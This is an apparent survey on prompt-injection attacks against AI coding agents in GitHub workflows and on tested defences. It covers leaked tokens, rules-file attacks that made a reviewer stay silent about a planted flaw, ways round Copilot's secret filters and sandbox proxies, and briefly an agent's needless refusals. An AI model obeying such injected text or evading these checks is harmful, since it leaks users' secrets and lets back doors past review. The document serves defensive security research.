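*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material before Khan published anything, then used prompt injection to steal the secrets. Khan calls the sorting workflow the most obvious route but says the attacker's first step is unclear. *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly exploited" the agent. The unauthorised release certainly happened, and prompt injection probably made it possible.

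Cline has since removed its AI sorting workflows and stopped using the cache in release jobs. It now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing, and it tests that revoked credentials no longer work. Cline had earlier told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that rule applied only to Cline's own pipeline. Anyone with the npm token could publish from another computer. Plate therefore advises maintainers who adopt trusted publishing to also turn off publishing with older tokens.

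### PromptPwnd and the stolen credentials

Cline's maintainers could have read about the danger before they added the workflow. *PromptPwnd*, which Daelman wrote for Aikido, had described the same combination of settings seventeen days earlier.

Daelman's main example was the workflow that sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI project. In a private copy with test credentials, a planted instruction led Gemini to write its API key and GitHub token into the text of the issue, where any visitor to a public project could have read them. The agent was allowed to run only four shell commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but editing an issue publishes whatever the agent writes there. A short list of tools gives little protection if one of them can publish and the job has access to secrets. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

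Aikido also said that the problem affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. This means that their workflows matched the pattern, not that anyone had attacked them. Daelman writes that only some workflows were confirmed to be exploitable. Aikido sells a scanner that looks for the pattern.

In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan published similar attacks on three agents, two of them found with other researchers. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

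| Agent | Attacker's text | What leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a proposed change | Anthropic key and GitHub token | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one command, updated the documentation and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini key | Paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500 |

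Copilot had the most protection. GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell, scanned changes for secrets before publishing them, and limited which addresses the agent could contact. Guan got past all three measures because the secrets were still in other processes on the same machine, the scan could detect secrets only in their usual form, and the network limit had to allow GitHub, where the agent publishes its work. The attack did require a person to assign the issue to Copilot first, but that person had seen only the harmless, visible part of the issue.

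GitHub called the exposure a known "architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further. Anthropic said its review component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objects that blocking one command leaves other ways to read the same secrets, and recommends giving an agent only the tools and secrets it needs. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE.

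In August, the security company Novee presented flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat conference. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that a single issue opened by a stranger could compromise a workflow.

### Rules files in a proposed change

Isbarov and colleagues tested agents in real GitHub workflows, using temporary projects that they deleted after each run. Some attacks planted text in an issue or in the description of a proposed change. In others, the change itself added a rules file, such as CLAUDE.md, so the harness loaded its standing instructions from the change that the agent was supposed to review.

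| Model | Successful attacks through descriptions and issues | Successful attacks through a rules file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

One of the rules-file attacks stole a token. The other needed neither a secret nor a shell, and used a code change that added a subtly flawed security check and a rules file claiming that another team reviewed code of that kind. Claude followed the file and did not mention the flaw, but reported the flaw when the file was absent. An attacker could use this to get a back door past an AI reviewer.

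The zeros in the table don't prove that a model is safe. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times, and five failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 43%. Khan's issue title shows that a different wording can work on a model that resists other attacks. The researchers also changed the trigger in Google's workflow so that outsiders' changes could reach the project's secrets, which GitHub normally prevents.

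Fourteen of 69 possible routes of attack worked when the workflows actually ran on GitHub. AgentDojo, a test that simulates an agent's tools, missed 10 of the 14, and two other simulators missed all of them. One reason is that GitHub's standard step for downloading a project saved the repository token in a file in the project folder, and the simulators had no such file.

### What the defaults protect

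In December 2025, according to Daelman, the Claude Code and Codex components by default ran only when started by someone with write access to the repository. Maintainers can turn this check off with one line in a workflow file, as Cline's had done for Claude Code. The Codex component also gives up administrator rights by default, so a maintainer would have to change two settings to expose it to attack. GitHub's AI Inference, a simpler component that sends a prompt to a model, can use GitHub's MCP server only if a maintainer enables it.

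Google's component originally did not check who started it, and one of Google's example workflows was exploitable. Wang and colleagues say Google has fixed this since they reported it.

They found 881 workflows in which a stranger's text could have reached a model and caused harm, and 362 of these had an effective check on who could use them. The component supplied a check in 335 cases, and the workflow's author added one in only 56 (some workflows had both). Few maintainers seem to add protection beyond the component's defaults.

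### LiteLLM: a stolen release without prompt injection

LiteLLM is a popular Python package that connects programs to language models from many companies. In October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of it without having to mislead a model. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the sequence, based on the company's own report:

1. On 27 May, an employee accidentally published the master key to a system that LiteLLM uses to run its agents. Staff removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
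2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter that system and took a GitHub token. The agents needed this token only to propose changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every project there.
3. The attacker used it to run workflows that stole the tokens of two engineers, then deleted the records of those runs.
4. On 21 October, the attacker pointed the release pipeline at a look-alike project and published version 1.107.0, which steals credentials and installs a back door.

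A release normally needed approval from a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

A researcher reported the malicious version within half an hour, and PyPI blocked it after about an hour and 45 minutes. Trusted publishing alone would probably not have prevented the release, because the attacker controlled the pipeline that PyPI would have trusted.

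Agents still contributed to the damage, because LiteLLM had stored the owner's token in that system so that its agents could propose changes. A token limited to that task would have been far less useful to the attacker.

### Which settings recur

| Case | How far it went | Could a stranger start the agent? | Access that made the harm possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Daelman's test | Leaked test credentials | Yes | Secrets in a job that could edit public issues |
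| Claude Code Security Review, Guan's test | Leaked credentials | Only if the project gave outsiders' changes access to secrets | Unrestricted tools, with keys in the environment |
| Copilot, Guan's test | Leaked credentials | No, a user had to assign the issue | Secrets in other processes on the machine |
| Cline | Unauthorised public release | Yes | A shell, a shared cache and nightly tokens that could publish main releases |
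| LiteLLM | Malicious public release | The attacker did not need to | An owner's token for agents that only proposed changes |

Excessive access is the only problem that the demonstrations and the confirmed attacks share. Blocking strangers would have closed the route that Cline's attacker probably used, but it would not have protected LiteLLM. Narrower credentials would have limited the damage in both attacks.

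Both companies also failed to revoke a credential they knew was exposed. Cline's npm token kept working for eight days after the company thought it had revoked it, and LiteLLM's master key for more than four months after it leaked. Demonstrations can't reveal this problem because they end once the researcher has the secret.

Cline is the only one of these cases in which prompt injection probably led to a public release, although Wang and colleagues found 496 exploitable workflows, and Nakibly and Babo found 43 hidden attacks in GitHub issues and pull requests. Most attempts may fail, but successful ones can also leave little evidence. The LiteLLM attacker deleted workflow records within minutes, and Guan found that a stolen key can appear in a job's log without any trace in the public discussion.

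## Tests of defences

A defence can make an agent less likely to read hostile material, make the model less likely to follow it, stop a harmful action or limit the resulting harm. Researchers have tested limits on what an agent can access less thoroughly than defences that judge text and actions, even though excessive access made the confirmed pipeline attacks possible.

### Approval by the user

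An approval prompt protects a developer only if the developer rejects dangerous commands. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic said the figure was 97% by August. This doesn't prove that people approve without reading, since a careful developer would also accept nearly every prompt if nearly every command were harmless.

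Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of approval fatigue. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, which could explain the low overall rate but doesn't easily explain the fall during a session.

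In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that people examine larger decisions more closely. A harness could therefore ask fewer, broader questions. But some of those rejections were probably about the software's design rather than its security, and a plan to "run the tests" would not reveal that a test was poisoned.

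### Approval by a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these questions with its probes and classifier. When a probe finds suspicious text, it adds a warning before the agent reads the text.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results to keep an attacker's text away from the classifier. It also withholds the agent's explanations so they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

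The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then checks again any action it would block. In Anthropic's March tests, the second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions. But it also raised the share of real harmful actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17%.

| Test material | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude Code at Anthropic | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
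| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Allowed a harmful action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Allowed a harmful action | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of testers | Allowed a harmful action | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Allowed a harmful action | 7% |
| 128 ambiguous requests in an outside test | Allowed a harmful action | 81% |

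The 52 real actions are too few for a precise estimate, and the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission for the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change) does not authorise overwriting the project's published history.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the outside test, which used only cases where the user's permission was unclear. Many risky changes also never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review. The 81% miss rate therefore applies to hard cases and the 11% to obvious ones.

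Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the study of testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer tasks.

The checks' effect on prompt injection is hard to measure in models that already resist it. In Trajectory Labs' evaluation, no attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off. That is about two attacks in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. OpenAI's reviewer agent had a clearer effect, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 19.03% to 5.83%.

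Anthropic says auto mode may slightly increase cost and delay, and it recommends using it in an isolated environment. After a false alarm, the agent usually makes one extra attempt, looking for another way to do the task.

Neither check helps much when the user unknowingly supplies the attacker's text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. Because the instruction came from the user, the classifier had no conflict with the user's wishes to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access could have prevented the theft.

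### Sandboxes

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only in the working folder, unless the user allows more, and reach the internet only through a proxy that checks each address against a list. It uses operating system features to enforce these limits on a command and every program that command starts, so they also apply to code inside a poisoned test.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, an attacker could send stolen files out. Without the file limit, a hijacked agent could give itself network access by changing files outside the project.

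The sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. That figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stops, although fewer prompts may help people pay attention to those that remain. In Li's tests, none of the 55 rule-breaking commands changed a file while Codex's sandbox was on, which is better evidence of protection.

By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer. Anthropic excludes certain folders, and users can exclude more. If a developer keeps secrets outside these folders, preventing their theft depends on restricting network access.

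An agent that can only contact approved addresses can still leak data through them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, needed access to Anthropic's servers. In one reported attack, a file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to that account, and the proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was approved. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own credential. Similarly, coding agents need access to GitHub to publish their work, but they can also publish secrets there.

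In July 2026, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel reported in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that they had got past the sandboxes of several agents, including Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI.

A virtual machine can provide a stronger boundary. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it, so an injected prompt or a careless click can let a command run without protection. The first version of Cowork put the whole agent in a virtual machine, with nothing outside that could grant an exception. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and companies' security software could not monitor what happened inside. Anthropic later moved the agent and local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, so only code runs inside it.

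### Training the model

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In the usual method, each training example contains a task with an injected instruction in its data and two possible answers, one that does only what the user asked and one that follows the injected instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, while keeping the model close to its original version so that it doesn't lose other abilities.

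Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, identify a problem with this method. The original model obeys injections, so keeping the new model close to it preserves some of the weakness. SecPO instead compares the new model's behaviour with what the original would do if the injection were absent:

**m = β × [log(N(good | attacked) ÷ O(good | clean)) − log(N(bad | attacked) ÷ O(bad | clean))]**

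N and O are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to an answer. "Attacked" and "clean" are the same input with and without the injection, and β sets how much weight the comparison gets. Training minimises log(1 + e^(−m)), which makes m larger. The older method uses the attacked input for both models. If an injection would have fooled the original model, m starts lower under SecPO, so that example changes the new model more during training.

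The researchers also trained against stronger attacks. For each example, another model proposed 240 injections over 30 rounds, and training used the most effective one. They tested the result on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model:

| Measure | Original model | Older method | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Success of 1,838 ready-made attacks on varied tasks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
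| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Training this model took seven hours on eight high-end processors and reused attacks generated while training a smaller model. Its performance on ordinary tasks did not noticeably fall. Caution may lower performance more in other companies' models. In another test, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of harmless tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and Chen and colleagues found that needless refusals contributed substantially to Opus's lower score.

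The attacks that still worked often presented a harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a Python environment, and the project's README listed a new file containing weak cryptography as a requirement for the tests. The agent repaired the environment and created the file. In 75 of the 140 successful ready-made attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might have noticed nothing wrong. SecPO raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90, which is still very little for someone trying to steal a publishing token.

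SecPO also assumes that the harness labels all text as trusted or untrusted, and that the model should ignore every instruction in the untrusted part. That doesn't suit a coding agent, which has to follow some of a project's instructions. This training also wouldn't stop a poisoned test.

### Screening skills and other inputs

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks a skill before the agent loads it. The program searches the skill for 530 suspicious patterns, such as references to files that hold credentials. If it finds none, it allows the skill. Otherwise it sends the relevant passages to a language model, which decides whether the skill is malicious. Sending only these passages reduced the text the model had to process by 77%.

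In a test on 1,650 skills, 9.1% of them malicious, SkillGate caught 76.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones. Two other scanners wrongly flagged 17.4% and 50.4%. The check took 0.8 seconds on average, and about 2.2 seconds when the language model had to decide.

The low false-alarm rate matters because most skills in a registry are probably harmless. Among 1,000 skills with 20 malicious ones, SkillGate would flag about 15 of the malicious skills, miss the other five, and wrongly flag about 11 harmless ones. About 58% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 3% for Cisco's scanner on the same mix.

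These rates apply to attackers who don't know SkillGate is in use. Yang and colleagues published its patterns, so an attacker could check a skill against them in advance. By default, a skill that matches no pattern never reaches the language model.

Simpler defences are more limited. Stripping hidden comments from issues removes only the attacks placed in those comments. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, adding security rules to an agent's prompt led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce thefts.

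### Separating data from control

Some designs keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tools to call and what to pass to each.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program with no language model in it, runs the plan.
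3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model that cannot call tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels each extracted value with its source and who may read it, then checks these labels against fixed policies before each tool call.

An injection can change an extracted value but can't add a step to the plan. The labels can also stop a correctly chosen tool from sending private data to the wrong person. They serve a purpose similar to Hardy's capabilities, because permission depends on the specific data as well as on who started the program.

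This protection can make an agent much less useful. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack success rate fell from 41.5% to zero, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 61.9% to 30.9%. They gave CaMeL fewer retries than its developers had, though the developers' own completion rate was only about 35%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. Half the completed tasks is more than a modest loss, though a stronger model might lose less.

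CaMeL's approach suits the office, travel and banking tasks in AgentDojo better than it suits programming, because an agent can't plan a bug fix before it has read the bug report and explored the code. When Hu and colleagues tested a strict design in which the privileged agent received nothing from the bug report, the system fixed none of the bugs.

Later designs let a little information through. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) allow only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to pass. For example, a quarantined agent reads a bug report and passes on the type of bug, the file's number in a list and the relevant line numbers. A second agent uses these to fix the bug without reading the report. Attack success fell to zero in tests on 180 real bug reports. However, Hu and colleagues, who include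 three of the same researchers, say that designs that restrict information this rigidly are often much less useful.

Twin Agent allows short written hints instead. One agent reads the bug report but can't run commands. The other runs commands but receives only hints of up to 100 characters, after a detector has checked them. Hu and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.2 on 232 bug-fixing tasks whose reports contained an injection:

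| Design | Bugs fixed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| No information from the report | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, attack adapted to its design | 62.5% | 4.7% |

Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent. Longer hints made it more useful but also easier to attack. It doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail, and an attacker who can file many bug reports gets many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 62%.

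The attacks in this test tried to create or delete a file. A 100-character hint is long enough to recommend a malicious package, but the test did not cover that attack. Both Twin Agent and the type-directed design protect against attacks in the bug report, but they let the privileged agent read the project, so they would not stop an attack planted in a rules file or one of the project's tests.

### Reducing what the agent can reach

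Isolating credentials can limit the harm even if every other defence fails. Claude Code on the web runs each session on Anthropic's servers and keeps Git credentials and signing keys outside the sandbox. Git runs inside the sandbox with only a limited credential for that session. A proxy checks each Git request, including which branch it would change, then adds the real GitHub token. A hijacked agent can't copy the token, though it could still put harmful code on a branch it is allowed to change.

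Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents*, an outside review of a related Anthropic service, calls this kind of separation the platform's strongest security feature. But the review found that the service added six addresses to the customer's list of permitted destinations without telling the customer.

Neither source measures how much this separation reduces theft or damage. The other ways of reducing an agent's reach also lack a measured effect, so the case for them rests on their design and on past incidents:

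- **Short-lived, narrow credentials** limit how long a stolen token works and what it can change. LiteLLM's attacker relied on an old key and an overly broad token. Expiry doesn't help if the attacker acts within minutes. Narrow tokens also take more work to set up, and a task may fail if its token allows too little.
- **Read-only tokens for sorting issues** stop the agent from changing code directly, but a separate job must then apply its labels. They would not have stopped the likely attack on Cline, which went through a shared cache. A read-only job therefore also needs to be kept apart from release jobs and their secrets.
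- **Human approval for releases** adds a check after the agent has finished, at the cost of slower releases. It works only if every way of publishing requires it and the attacker can't approve the release. The attackers got around such rules at both Cline and LiteLLM.
- **Pinned, reviewed add-ons** prevent unexpected updates, though they also delay security fixes until somebody reviews them. The harness has to verify the pin, which several agents failed to do. Anthropic notes that users can't pin a remote MCP server, because its operator can change it at any time. A reviewed add-on can also deliver somebody else's malicious text.

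Official guidance also supports limiting what an agent can reach. One example is David C's post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, though it does not measure the effect of each restriction.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Factor lowered | Best measurement | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by the user | Chance controls fail | Testers rejected 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands | Attention falls as prompts accumulate |
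| Approval by a classifier | Chance controls fail | Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands | Unclear permission, and project edits it doesn't review |
| Sandbox | Chance controls fail, and harm within reach | None of Li's 55 commands changed a file in Codex with no allow rules | Readable secrets, misuse of approved addresses, and escapes |
| Training with SecPO | Chance the model complies | Success within 800 attempts fell from 81.3% to 8.8%, on non-coding tasks | Harmful steps that seem necessary, and poisoned code |
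| Screening with SkillGate | Share of material that is malicious | Caught 76.9% of malicious skills and flagged 1.13% of harmless ones | Attackers who know its patterns |
| CaMeL | Chance the model complies, and chance controls fail | Attack success fell from 41.5% to zero, but completed tasks fell by half | Programming tasks that can't be planned in advance |
| Twin Agent | Chance the model complies | Attack success fell from 97.0% to zero, or 4.7% with adapted attacks | Attacks planted in the project itself |
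| Secrets kept outside the agent | Harm within reach | No measured effect | The agent can still misuse the access it has |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Harm within reach | No measured effect | Attacks that finish before the credential expires |
| Read-only tokens for sorting issues | Harm within reach | No measured effect | Shared caches, other secrets and false labels |
| Human approval for releases | Chance controls fail | No measured effect | Stolen approvers' accounts and other ways to publish |
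| Pinned, reviewed add-ons | Share of material that is malicious | No measured effect | Unverified pins, remote servers and hostile data |
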